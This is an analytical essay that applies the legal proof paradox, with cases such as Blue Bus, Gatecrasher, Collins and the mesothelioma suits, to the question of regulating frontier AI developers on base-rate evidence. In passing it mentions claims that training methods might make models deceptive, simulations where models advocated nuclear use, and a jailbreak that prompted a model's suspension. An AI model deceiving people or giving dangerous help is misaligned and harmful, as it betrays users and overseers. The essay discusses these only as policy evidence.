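# Can base-rate arguments alone justify regulating frontier AI developers?

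## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A base-rate argument concludes that a particular thing is probably dangerous because danger is common in the class it belongs to. A doctor reasons this way when inferring hepatitis from yellow skin and nausea, as does an insurer who charges a nineteen-year-old driver more. Similar reasoning underlies some proposals to regulate frontier developers, the small number of companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These proposals would put legal duties on every such company because of what frontier models in general can or might do. Critics want evidence against a particular model or developer first.

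A similar dispute arises in law when the only evidence linking a defendant to a wrong is that most members of some group did it and the defendant belongs to that group. Lawyers call such evidence bare or naked statistics, and philosophers call the problem it raises the proof paradox. Most of the discussion focuses on three imaginary cases.

### Blue Bus, Gatecrasher and Prisoners

In the Blue Bus example, a bus injures a pedestrian and nobody can tell which company it belonged to. The Blue Bus Company runs most of the buses in the area. Its share is 80% in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) takes from the law professor Laurence Tribe, and 70% or 75% in later tellings. The pedestrian sues the Blue Bus Company, and her only evidence is its market share.

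In the Gatecrasher case, a thousand people watch an event at a stadium, but the organisers sold only ten tickets, so 990 people got in without paying. The organisers sue one spectator, John. The chance that he is a gatecrasher is 99%, and they have no other evidence against him. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who devised the case in the 1970s, used a rodeo and much closer odds. In his version, 499 of the thousand had paid, so the chance of non-payment was 50.1%. Even so, Cohen thought, "our intuitions of justice revolt" at a judgment for the organisers.

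Prisoners moves the problem into criminal law. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. Nobody can say which one took no part, and the state puts a single prisoner on trial. The probability that he is guilty is again 99%.

Most people who consider these cases would not hold the individual liable. Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, calls this the "standard" intuition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several psychological experiments that found the same reluctance. A variation on Blue Bus shows that the reluctance does not depend on the size of the number. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare the 70% market share with an eyewitness who identifies the bus as a Blue Bus and is right about 70% of the time. Courts readily accept the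 eyewitness, even though about thirty of every hundred buses she identifies this way belong to somebody else, the same error rate as the market-share evidence.

Blue Bus comes from a real lawsuit, *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, in which the highest court of Massachusetts ruled in 1945 that "mathematical chances" alone could not support liability. But courts have not been consistent. Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, contrast that ruling with *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, where a truck with a Hertz logo caused an accident and Hertz owned 90% of the yellow trucks with that logo. A Michigan appeals court was willing to presume that Hertz owned the truck in the accident. The intuition is widespread, but neither scholars nor judges treat it as settled law.

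### Standard of proof, burden of proof, reference class

A standard of proof fixes how strong the evidence must be before a court may treat a claim as established. The cases are a paradox because John's 99% meets even the strictest standard. Civil courts in the English-speaking world require a "preponderance of the evidence" or "balance of probabilities", which seems to mean anything over 50%. An intermediate American standard, "clear and convincing evidence", might correspond to 75% or 80%. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which has no official figure, though some theorists suggest 90% or 95%.

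Those theorists, the legal probabilists, also have an account of where a threshold should lie. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant did it. On the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a finding against the defendant is justified when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (cost of condemning an innocent party) / (cost of clearing a guilty one).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1 and the threshold is 50%, as in a civil suit. If condemning the innocent is nine times worse, the threshold rises to 90%. The threshold can also be below 50%. For a regulator, if leaving a dangerous developer alone would be nine times worse than restricting a safe one, the threshold is 10%. A jury and a regulator could therefore face the same odds and both be right to act differently. The formula doesn't address the puzzle itself, because it takes *p* as given, regardless of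 the kind of evidence behind it.

The burden of proof is a separate rule. A court can't leave a case undecided because the evidence ran out, so the law has to settle in advance who loses when that happens. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes the burden as the rule about which party bears the consequences of an unproven fact. Some legal systems split it in two, so that one party may have to produce enough evidence to get an issue considered, while the other has to persuade the court. In all three imaginary cases the burden lies on the accuser. If it moved to the other side, John would lose at once, because the organisers never issued ticket stubs and he has none to show. When everybody is short of evidence about a technology, the choice of who carries the burden could by itself do much to decide whether the technology is regulated.

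A reference class is the group in which somebody counts a frequency before applying it to one member. In John's case, it is the people in the stadium. An AI model belongs to several reference classes, such as all language models, models above a certain size and models from one company. The frequency of trouble may differ between these classes, which is a serious difficulty for base-rate arguments about frontier AI.

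### The parallel with frontier AI

On the AI side of the comparison, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes rules for highly capable foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Its 24 contributors come from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. Their definition includes models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, not only those that *do*. This is because many of the precautions they recommend have to come before anybody knows what a model can do, and nobody can reliably predict which models will be dangerous. They suggest using the amount of computation that goes into training as a first way to identify these models.

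In 2023 the same contributors did not think any model then in use had reached the level of danger they had in mind, but they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might. They therefore based their case on the models as a class and how they were developing, rather than on any particular model's record.

Lawmakers have already adopted categories of this kind. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists "dual-use foundation models" from an American executive order and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" from the European Union's AI Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply the rules to large developers instead of particular models. That changes the reference class from models to companies, but the trigger (the fact that brings somebody under the duty) is still membership of a class.

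A developer whose next model happens to be harmless is somewhat like John, because it can't prove its innocence. The Center for Data Innovation makes this complaint in business terms, calling overly broad rules a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. It adds that a poorly defined class also misses some risky systems.

Regulation can also start from evidence about a single model. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that in effect suspended access to it worldwide. The government later lifted the controls. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports that another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's guardrails, and had alerted officials, but that nobody had done a systematic evaluation or determined that Fable was riskier than its competitors. The Cato Institute objects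 that the government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert assessment. The order rested on case-specific evidence, meaning evidence from or about the particular model or developer, which lawyers would call individualized. Such evidence can still be weak, and on both accounts it was rather thin here.

No published work seems to connect the proof paradox directly to AI regulation, though Enoch and colleagues remark that the same problem can arise in public policy, and about future dangerousness as well as past acts. The closest work is Schauer and Zeckhauser's *Regulation by generalization* (2007), which defends laws that target innocent conduct because it usually accompanies guilty conduct. For example, anyone who crosses the American border with more than $10,000 in cash must file a report. Carrying the cash is legal, but people who do it are much more likely than other travellers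 to be laundering money or trafficking drugs. Schauer and Zeckhauser think most legal distaste for such rules is mistaken, and that ordinary regulation would be impossible without generalizations of this sort.

### Three kinds of general evidence

In the law cases, the general evidence is always a count of the members of a group. In AI policy, the term "general evidence" has to cover more, because people who argue from the whole class of frontier models rely on at least three kinds of evidence.

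Some of the evidence consists of observed frequencies: researchers put models through a test many times and count how often something bad happens. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. This is a base rate in the strict sense, a count of outcomes in a defined set of trials, but it covers only simulations. Lohn points out that experts still don't know how real crises would unfold or how far people would defer to a machine's advice. There is nothing to count for the outcome that worries people most. The Center for AI Policy concedes in *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* that nobody has ever seen the catastrophes AI researchers predict, so nobody has statistics on their likelihood, but it denies that this is a good reason to delay regulation.

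Expert forecasts fill part of that gap. Matthew Tokson, writing in Lawfare in September 2024, argued for precautionary regulation partly on the ground that a majority of experts see a substantial risk of catastrophic harm. A forecast often looks like a base rate because it is given as a percentage, but it is a person's judgment rather than a count of past cases, and these judgments differ widely. Lohn cites a study in which a group of "concerned" forecasters put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.25 and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.001, a 250-fold difference.

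Lohn explains the difference with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, you might reasonably say 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. But the die could have as few as one star or as many as four. The figure of 1/3 doesn't show how much of your uncertainty comes from ignorance about the die and how much from the randomness of the roll. Lohn argues that ignorance is the dominant source of uncertainty about existential risk from AI.

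The rest are theoretical arguments about what sufficiently capable systems would tend to do, given how developers build them. For example, Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote that some researchers think current training methods might by default produce systems that are able and inclined to deceive people. Such an argument doesn't depend on counting past incidents, so if it is sound, it applies even to a model that nobody has built yet. But if one of its premises is false, no number of incidents elsewhere can make it sound.

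So only observed frequencies are strictly base rates, and the proof paradox arose from cases involving frequencies. Extending the lawyers' suspicion of bare statistics to a forecast or a theory requires a separate argument. A theory about training, for instance, offers a reason why *this* model would be dangerous, while the Blue Bus Company's market share offers no reason why the bus in a particular accident would be one of its own.

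Evidence can be both statistical and case-specific. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy, 2026) proposes a method that tests one AI system from the outside and computes an upper limit on its true failure rate. Because that limit is about the particular system being judged, it is more like the eyewitness's testimony than the market share.

### Five measures a government might take

"Regulating" a developer can mean anything from requiring it to file a form to shutting down a product, and an argument that supports the first may not support the second. Five measures, very roughly in order of severity, cover most of the range.

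1. Disclosure. The developer has to tell the government something. Under Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, a duty that LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* examines.
2. Compulsory testing. The developer has to examine its model for dangerous capabilities, or let outsiders do it. Anderljung and colleagues include both in their minimum safety standards.
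3. Approval before release. The developer has to run tests and then wait for a licence that depends on the results, as drug companies do. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation and see several respects in which it fits frontier AI badly. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would have developers of high-risk systems present evidence that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator.
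4. Prohibition. The government forbids a model, or a whole kind of model. The order against Fable 5 worked as a temporary prohibition of one.
5. Punishment or damages. The developer pays, or its managers do, for a wrong or a harm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for holding developers liable for creating risks too large to insure, at the point where a smaller accident brings such a risk to light.

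The order is only approximate, since a modest award of damages may cost a company far less than a year's wait for a licence, and a prohibition can ruin a developer that nobody has accused of anything. But Blue Bus and Gatecrasher are suits for money and Prisoners is a murder trial, so the intuition that protects John comes entirely from cases about punishment and damages. It is not obvious that he could object in the same way if the stadium only asked every spectator to fill in a card.

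## Why lawyers and philosophers distrust bare statistics

American courts were refusing to decide cases on bare odds decades before philosophers had theories about what is wrong with doing so. Blue Bus is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1945. At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop when a bus coming towards her at about forty miles an hour forced her to the right, and she hit a parked car. She described the bus as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, which had the only franchise to run a bus line on Main Street. According to its timetable, a bus left Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute trip along that road, so one of its buses should have been nearby at the time.

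The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, so the jury never decided the case, and the higher court agreed. Private and chartered buses could also use Main Street, so the ownership of the bus was "a matter of conjecture". The court borrowed two comparisons from an earlier ruling. A court can't find that an undescribed new car was coloured just because most of this year's cars are coloured rather than black, or that a particular man did not die of cancer just because most men don't. The court held that for a claim to succeed, whoever decides the case must have "actual belief in its truth". The philosopher Georgi Gardiner points out in *The Reasonable and the Relevant* that nobody had counted any buses. The ruling is therefore a better precedent against guessing from a company's general position than against relying on a solid figure of 80%.

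The prosecution in *People v. Collins*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1968, used badly flawed statistics. In June 1964, somebody pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young blonde woman running away, and a neighbour saw a woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a bearded Black man. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fitted the description. Brooks couldn't identify either of them and the neighbour's identification was shaky, so the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, by which the probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied probabilities of his own for six characteristics, including one in ten for a car being partly yellow, one in four for a man having a moustache,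 and one in ten for a girl having a ponytail. The product was one in 12 million, and he invited the jury to treat it as the chance that the Collinses were innocent.

He had no evidence for any of the six figures. The characteristics weren't independent either, since men with beards usually have moustaches. And the chance that a random couple fits a description is not the chance that a couple who fit it are innocent. In an appendix the court worked out what the prosecutor's own number implied. Let *p* be one in 12 million and *N* the number of couples who might have been in the area. If at least one couple fits the description, the probability that more than one does is

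[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* − *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)] / [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*].

This probability is about 41% when *N* is close to 12 million, so even on the prosecutor's figures there was a good chance that Los Angeles had a second couple like the Collinses.

The court reversed Malcolm's conviction with one dissent (Janet had not appealed). *Collins* is weaker support for distrusting statistics than its fame suggests, because the arithmetic was so bad that judges with no objection to statistics would also have reversed. The court said it saw no inherent conflict between mathematics and law, but it also called the whole enterprise "gravely misguided", even apart from the errors. Correct arithmetic could at best have shown how rare such couples are, not which of the few robbed Brooks.

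### What mock jurors do

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells published experiments in which mock jurors read about a woman who had watched a bus kill her dog but couldn't identify the bus. One group learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road and the Gray Bus Company for 20%. Another group learned that an attendant had recorded a Blue Bus on the road at the relevant time, and that a second witness said the attendant's records were wrong 20% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a Blue Bus had killed the dog at 80% on average, so the first group hadn't misunderstood the traffic figures. But only 8.2% of that group found against the company, compared with 67.1% of the second.

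Wells also tested two versions of a case involving tyre tracks. In one, an official testified that the tracks at the scene matched 80% of the Blue Bus Company's buses and 20% of the Gray Bus Company's. In the other, he said he believed a particular blue bus was responsible, based on a matching technique that was right 80% of the time. Jurors again put the probability at 80% in both versions, but they tended to find against the company only when the official stated a belief. Wells suggested that jurors ignore evidence unless its truth depends on the answer to the disputed question, as the official's belief does and the traffic figures do not.

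Later experiments give some reason to doubt the intuition. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé found in 1999 that jurors were less willing to blame the Blue Bus Company when they could easily imagine a grey bus doing it, even if they thought the probability was the same. In 2012 Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes added a witness who had been shown under cross-examination to be unreliable. The witness changed verdicts without changing jurors' estimates of the probability, and it is hard to see how that could be rational. But the researchers also found that jurors who sided with the company tended to agree that it is unfair to blame it without proof of direct involvement. That looks like a moral objection rather than a mistake about numbers, and philosophers have tried in several ways to find a sound basis for it.

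### A missing causal link

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that bare statistics lack the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. As Gardiner explains in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, Thomson counts evidence as individualized (case-specific) when it has that connection. The evidence may help cause the crime, as a gambling debt can help cause a theft, or result from it, as a thief's fingerprints do. The two may also share a cause: a man who swears at a police officer and attacks a pedestrian later that evening may have done both out of rage. In Blue Bus, a blue bus causes the eyewitness to believe that she saw one, but the company's market share neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. Thomson thought that causal evidence provides a kind of guarantee that even very good odds cannot.

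Gardiner finds this guarantee hard to define, because a lot of causal evidence is weak. For example, a witness may vaguely recall sandals because the attacker wore them. Another problem is that an innocent defendant has committed no crime that could have caused the evidence, so nothing against him could count as individualized, yet an honest but mistaken eyewitness seems to provide individualized evidence. Some statistics also have a causal link to the crime. In an example from Michael Blome-Tillmann, Oppy walks past a venue, notices crowds getting in without paying, and joins them. The high rate of gatecrashing helped to cause his offence, but convicting him on the rate alone seems no better than convicting John. *Just probabilities* (Lee-Stronach, 2023) combines Thomson's idea with modern methods of causal inference and concludes that legal standards are probability thresholds after all,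 but that courts need more than statistics to work out the probabilities.

Suppose a regulator forbids a developer to release a new model only because its training used more than a set amount of computation and most earlier models above that level turned out to be dangerous. No such record exists, so this assumes stronger evidence than regulators have. On the causal account, the developer has a weaker complaint than the Blue Bus Company, because computation is one of the causes of what a model can do, whereas market share doesn't cause any bus to force a car off the road. If developers train all their largest models in similar ways, their methods could also be a common cause of danger in the earlier models and in this one. But the regulator has to be able to say what the cause is. If it knows only how many earlier models were dangerous, and not why, it is in much the same position as the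 pedestrian.

### Whether the finding would have been the same

Enoch and colleagues approach the puzzle through a lottery. You hold one ticket out of a million, and the draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You can be extremely confident that your ticket lost, but most people would say you don't *know* that it did. Now suppose your chance of winning was one in a thousand, but you have checked the newspaper and your number isn't among the winners. Newspapers occasionally misprint things, so there is still a small chance that you won, say one in a million. Most people would say that you do know you lost. The odds are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

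Enoch and colleagues' explanation is that the newspaper report depends on the result. If your ticket had won, the paper would very probably have printed its number, and you would have believed you had won. In the first lottery, you would still have believed you had lost, because the odds would have been the same. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. The market-share evidence in Blue Bus fails this test. If the bus had belonged to another company, the Blue Bus Company would still have had its 70% share, and the court would still have found against it. The eyewitness, however, would probably have described a different bus. Similarly, a court that relied on the 99% would have found against John even if he had been one of the ten people who paid.

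This is perhaps the best account of why John has a grievance. Gardiner finds it a plausible principle of justice that a court should be able to say it would not have convicted the defendant if he were innocent. Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should sacrifice accuracy for knowledge, and they defend sensitivity because of its effect on people's incentives to obey the law.

Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, objects that sensitivity depends on facts the court can't see. Suppose the eyewitness told the truth about the bus, but she has a grudge against the company and would have named it whatever she saw. Her evidence is insensitive, yet a court that doesn't know about the grudge is right to rely on it. In Smith's other example, a hundred people walk out of an electronics shop with televisions during a riot, and only one of them has paid. The police stop Joe,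 who is carrying a television. Suppose he stole it, but only because he saw other people looting. If he hadn't stolen it, he would have gone home without a television and there would have been no evidence against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive, but a court would still be wrong to convict him just because 99 of the hundred were thieves. Enoch and colleagues can partly answer this by saying that good eyewitness evidence is typically sensitive and good statistical evidence typically isn't.

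Joe's case suggests that whether the regulator would have made the same decision about a safe model depends on how the model would have been safe. If the developer would most likely have trained something smaller and less capable, the model would have been under the threshold and the regulator would have left it alone. If the developer would most likely have put better safeguards on a model of the same size, the regulator would still have prohibited it, because it would have been over the threshold and the earlier models would still have been dangerous. The complaint is therefore strongest for a developer that has spent its money on safeguards and not given up any capability.

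A prohibition based on a competent test of this model would be much less open to the complaint, since a safe model would probably have passed. A test that nearly every large model fails, safe or not, gives an insensitive result, even though that result is case-specific evidence. The complaint also assumes that the regulator is finding the model *dangerous*. If the law applies to models above a certain amount of computation, whether or not they are dangerous, the regulator only has to find out how much computation the developer used, and that finding is highly sensitive.

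### Mistakes that need explaining

Smith's own theory distinguishes unlikely events from abnormal ones, so "normal" here doesn't mean "frequent". It would be unlikely for your lottery ticket to win, but not abnormal. You would be astonished, but some ticket has to win, so there would be nothing to investigate. But if a walker sees what looks like a sheep in a meadow and there is no sheep, there has to be some explanation, such as a dog that looks like a sheep or a trick of the light. Smith says that evidence *normically supports* a claim if it would take more explaining for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true.

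If the eyewitness in Blue Bus is wrong, there must be a reason, such as that she lied, she hallucinated, or another company's bus had a Blue Bus logo on it. No such reason is needed if the bus belonged to another company despite Blue Bus's market share. Smith calls the kind of support the eyewitness provides "normic support", and thinks a court needs it before it can find against anybody. A court can judge whether it has normic support from the evidence in front of it, which it can't do for sensitivity. Smith thinks it would also be unjust to tell Joe's family and employer that he was a thief, or even to believe it privately, knowing only that 99 in a hundred were.

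Enoch and colleagues doubt that the law should distinguish mistakes that need an explanation from those that don't, because both harm the defendant equally. Gardiner replies that a court wrongs an innocent person if all it can say afterwards is that some verdicts will be wrong. That may be true, but it comes close to restating the intuition that the theory was supposed to explain.

A more technical difficulty is that bare statistics sometimes do give normic support. Silva (2025), in *Legal Standards of Proof*, imagines a young man called Luis whose family has protested at almost every local bullfight for fifteen years. Security guards know the whole family by sight and almost always turn them away, so the family almost always gatecrashes. Months after one event, at which only 300 of the thousand spectators had paid, the organisers find photographs of Luis in the stands. Nobody saw how he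 got in, and he has never been known to protest. If he did pay, we would need an explanation of how he got past the guards, so the evidence gives normic support to the claim that he gatecrashed. But Silva thinks it would be wrong to hold him liable because of what his relatives do.

Silva's solution is to require a narrower kind of normic support, based on knowledge of the individual's own dispositions. Someone who has seen his mother lock her car thousands of times can reasonably conclude that she locked it today. If she didn't, she must have been in a hurry or pressed the wrong button. This reasoning is statistical, but the statistics are about her own choices. Silva finds the same distinction in the case of Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler arrested at JFK airport with 427.4 grams of heroin on the last of eight trips. His sentence depended on how much he had carried on all eight. A statistician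 used data on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport to estimate a 99% chance that he had brought in at least 2,090.2 grams on the other seven. An appeals court threw out the sentence because this evidence wasn't specific to Shonubi, as evidence of his own previous dealings might have been.

If the regulator in the AI example knows only that most large models have been dangerous, a safe one needs no more explanation than a bus from another company. But suppose it has good reason to believe that a particular training method makes models deceive people. If a developer used that method and the model turned out to be honest, that would need explaining. A theoretical argument can therefore give normic support where a frequency doesn't, as long as there is good reason to believe the theory.

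Silva's narrower test is harder for the regulator to pass. If the regulator relies on how rival companies' models behaved, it treats the developer like Luis. The model's own behaviour over thousands of trials is better evidence, but even that may not qualify, because the dispositions Silva has in mind are connected with what a thing is supposed to do. In his example, the heart's function is to pump blood, and the whooshing sound it makes is a by-product. Dangerous behaviour in an AI model is usually more like the whooshing. A company's habit of choosing to skip safety tests might fit Silva's account better than its model's tendency to fail them.

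### Possibilities the evidence leaves open

Gardiner's own proposal comes from a theory of knowledge. A father at the zoo can know that a striped animal is a zebra even though he couldn't tell it from a cleverly disguised mule, because that possibility is too far-fetched to matter. But if he can't tell a zebra from an okapi, he doesn't know it's a zebra, because zoos do keep okapis. Gardiner thinks legal proof works similarly. To prove a claim on the balance of probabilities, a party has to rule out the most ordinary ways it could be false. Higher standards of proof require ruling out more remote ones as well.

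Suppose a woman says that a builder agreed to build her a conservatory. She has to rule out the possibility that she misunderstood him or mistook his enthusiasm for a promise, which a signed contract would normally do. Under a higher standard of proof, she might also have to show that she didn't forge the signature. Even in a criminal trial, she wouldn't have to rule out a conspiracy between herself, his secretary and the notary.

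In Blue Bus, the claim would most obviously be false if the bus belonged to somebody else. The market share makes this less probable but doesn't rule it out. The account also fits the Massachusetts court's comment on Betty Smith's evidence, that an exclusive franchise for a bus line didn't exclude chartered buses.

It is hard to say which possibilities are remote without going back to probabilities. If an eyewitness is wrong 30% of the time, the possibility of a mistake doesn't seem remote. Gardiner suggests several things that might determine remoteness, including what normally happens and what a good inquirer would check, but doesn't settle on one. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* argues that neither this account nor a version of the normic one meets all the requirements for a theory of legal proof, and suggests that no explanation purely in terms of knowledge and evidence is likely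 to. Ross raises a problem for all the leading theories. As different kinds of incriminating statistics pile up against one person, it becomes harder to believe that a court must still ignore them. A regulator with frequencies, forecasts and theory all pointing the same way could make a similar argument, provided that they don't all rest on the same few observations. It is easy to treat overlapping evidence as independent, as the *Collins* prosecutor did with beards and moustaches.

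A very large model might be safe for several ordinary reasons. It might never have acquired the dangerous skill, its safeguards might work, or ordinary users might have no access to the part that matters. Knowing that it is a frontier model doesn't rule out any of these, however many other frontier models have been dangerous, but testing it could. If the model gives correct instructions for something dangerous every time a tester asks, the regulator can dismiss the first two possibilities. On Gardiner's account, a fairly modest set of tests could justify a finding that a very high base rate could not.

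All of this concerns verdicts. Gardiner thinks that the standards police must meet before stopping or arresting somebody probably work differently, which would explain why they can arrest more people for a crime than could have committed it. But the distrust of bare statistics extends to searches too, which matters because a regulator might compare ordering a test to a search rather than a conviction. In one of Gardiner's examples, police search underage students arriving at an undergraduate party because reliable studies show that underage drinking is ubiquitous at most such parties. Gardiner finds the search dubious, even though the studies easily meet the threshold for "reasonable suspicion", usually put at somewhere between 10% and 50%. Seeing a particular student being sick in the bushes would be different. Applied strictly to AI, this view would require some sign of trouble in a particular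 model before the government could order a test of it, although testing is often the only way to find such a sign.

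## The case for letting statistics decide

A court that ignores bare statistics will often make more mistakes than one that follows them. Suppose unidentified buses injure a hundred pedestrians in a town where the Blue Bus Company causes 80% of bus accidents, and all hundred sue the company. Courts would get about eighty cases wrong if they dismissed every claim, but only about twenty wrong if they found for every pedestrian. Anyone who favors dismissal has to explain what justifies roughly sixty more mistakes.

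### Choosing courts for your children

In a thought experiment, Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose the criminal courts under which their children will live. System A convicts people only when a standard philosophers favour is met, such as that the court knows they are guilty or that the evidence is sensitive. System B does worse by that standard but is less likely to convict an innocent person. Enoch and colleagues think choosing System A would be "epistemological fetishism".

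Enoch, Fisher and Spectre return to the example in a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, and ask how many more false convictions you would accept so that courts could know, rather than merely believe correctly, that the people they convict are guilty. They think the answer is obviously none, and they say the same of false acquittals. Criminal justice causes so much misery and costs so much that only something very important, such as preventing violent crime, could justify having it. Courts that acquit more guilty people give up some of that benefit, so you would also have to say how many extra assaults and murders you would accept for the sake of knowledge. If knowledge is worth those harms, it is hard to see why courts shouldn't also insist on *knowing that they know*. Enoch and colleagues admit that the argument is less striking in civil suits, where often only insurers'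 money is at stake.

The philosopher Sarah Moss has replied that nobody can know an innocent person is guilty, so a rule of convicting only when guilt is known can't add false convictions. But a legal system can only tell its courts to try to follow that rule, and Enoch and colleagues point out that courts can fail. Whether trying makes courts more accurate is an empirical question. If it does, the gain in accuracy is already reason enough to try.

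The thought experiment assumes that System B is more accurate, but it gives no reason to think that a court would be more accurate if it used statistics like the ones in *Collins*. Enoch and colleagues also don't conclude that courts should always follow good statistics, since they accept that other things can outweigh accuracy. For example, American courts exclude reliable evidence that the police obtained illegally, to discourage the police from doing it again. Enoch and colleagues' own objection to bare statistics is also about incentives. So John may still have a good complaint, but it can't just be that the court didn't *know* he was a gatecrasher.

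### How probable is probable enough

Legal probabilists weigh mistakes by how bad they are, since simply counting them would treat them all as equally bad. They derive their inequality by comparing the expected harm of the two possible verdicts.

Let *p* again be the probability that the defendant did it, *F* the cost of wrongly finding against him, and *A* the cost of wrongly clearing him. A finding against him is a mistake only if he didn't do it, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Clearing him is a mistake only if he did, so its expected cost is *pA*. The court should find against him when

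(1 − *p*)*F* < *pA*.

Divide both sides by *F* and write *r* for *A*/*F*, the cost of a wrong acquittal divided by the cost of a wrong finding. The condition becomes 1 − *p* < *pr*, or

*p* > 1/(1 + *r*).

Setting *r* = 1 gives the civil threshold of 1/2, and *r* = 1/9 gives the criminal one of 1/(10/9), or 90%.

The formula also shows that people who reject bare statistics because of the harm mistakes do must think a wrong finding of liability is much worse than a wrong dismissal. They would have to think it at least four times as bad to dismiss a claim against the Blue Bus Company when it is 80% likely to be liable, and at least ninety-nine times as bad to let John off when he is 99% likely to be liable. The second ratio is hard to believe when the dispute is about the price of a ticket.

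The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes several complications. The formula includes only the harm from mistakes, and a fuller version would add the benefits of correct decisions. A 90% threshold also doesn't guarantee that nine guilty people go free for every innocent person convicted, because the ratio depends on how strong the evidence is across the cases that come to trial. And if the threshold depends on how harmful mistakes are, a murder charge may need stronger proof than a charge of petty theft, a conclusion not everybody accepts.

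A bigger difficulty is deciding what *p* is. The legal scholar David Kaye argued in 1979 that when a claimant offers only a statistic, the court should find the lack of other evidence suspicious and lower its estimate of *p*. His argument applies better to Blue Bus, where the pedestrian may not have looked very hard for witnesses, than to Gatecrasher or Prisoners, where there is no other evidence to find. A regulator would invite the same suspicion if it relied on the record of other companies' models when it could have tested the model it wanted to regulate.

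Courts already accept some evidence that is largely statistical. When the police search a database and find somebody whose DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, the expert can only give the probability that an unrelated person would match. Some American appeals courts have upheld convictions based on such a match alone. Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, deny that American law has any general objection to bare statistics. They say courts mostly want reliable evidence, and strange hypothetical cases have misled philosophers. They cite a 2014 decision by the Massachusetts court that had ruled against Betty Smith, which called fingerprint identification "necessarily probabilistic" and held that a jury could convict on it. Defenders of the standard intuition can reply that a fingerprint or a DNA sample is a trace that somebody left at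 the scene, which a market share is not. Allen and Smiciklas think this distinction makes no difference in American courts.

### When nobody can identify the wrongdoer

Ross's *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* focuses on unfairness to the victim, while most writing on the proof paradox focuses on unfairness to the defendant. Rules of evidence apply to whole classes of cases, so a rule that bare statistics are never enough means that the pedestrian will lose every case like Blue Bus. Ross uses the term "epistemic gap" for a situation in which somebody has wrongfully caused harm, we know which group the wrongdoer belongs to, and the victim can't get the usual kinds of evidence about which member of the group it was. He argues that refusing to use statistics in this situation can be a serious injustice, and he bases the argument on two real series of lawsuits.

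The first concerns mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that is almost always caused by breathing in asbestos. To win an ordinary negligence suit, a victim has to prove that she suffered harm, that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Many mesothelioma victims could prove the first three against several employers. But the disease typically begins thirty years or more after exposure, and scientists couldn't show whose asbestos had started it. According to a theory popular at the time, a single fibre might be enough to start the disease, in which case one employer had caused all of it and the others had caused none. Each employer could therefore argue that one of the others had probably caused it.

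In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, made an exception that let a victim recover from any employer whose breach of duty had materially increased the risk, without showing which employer had caused the disease. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unfair to an employer, but thought the unfairness "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim". In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the same court limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma the same year, so a victim can again recover full damages from one employer, which can then try to recover from the rest. This protects victims whose other employers have gone out of business.

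The exception went furthest in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Enid Costello had worked in the office of a factory that made steel drums, and died of mesothelioma at 74. Her employer had wrongly exposed her to asbestos, but only lightly. The trial judge calculated that this exposure had added 18% to the amount she would have breathed in anyway from the general atmosphere. The employer argued that her family had to show the exposure had more than doubled her risk, since only then would the factory's asbestos more likely than not have caused her disease. All seven judges rejected this argument and held the employer liable in full.

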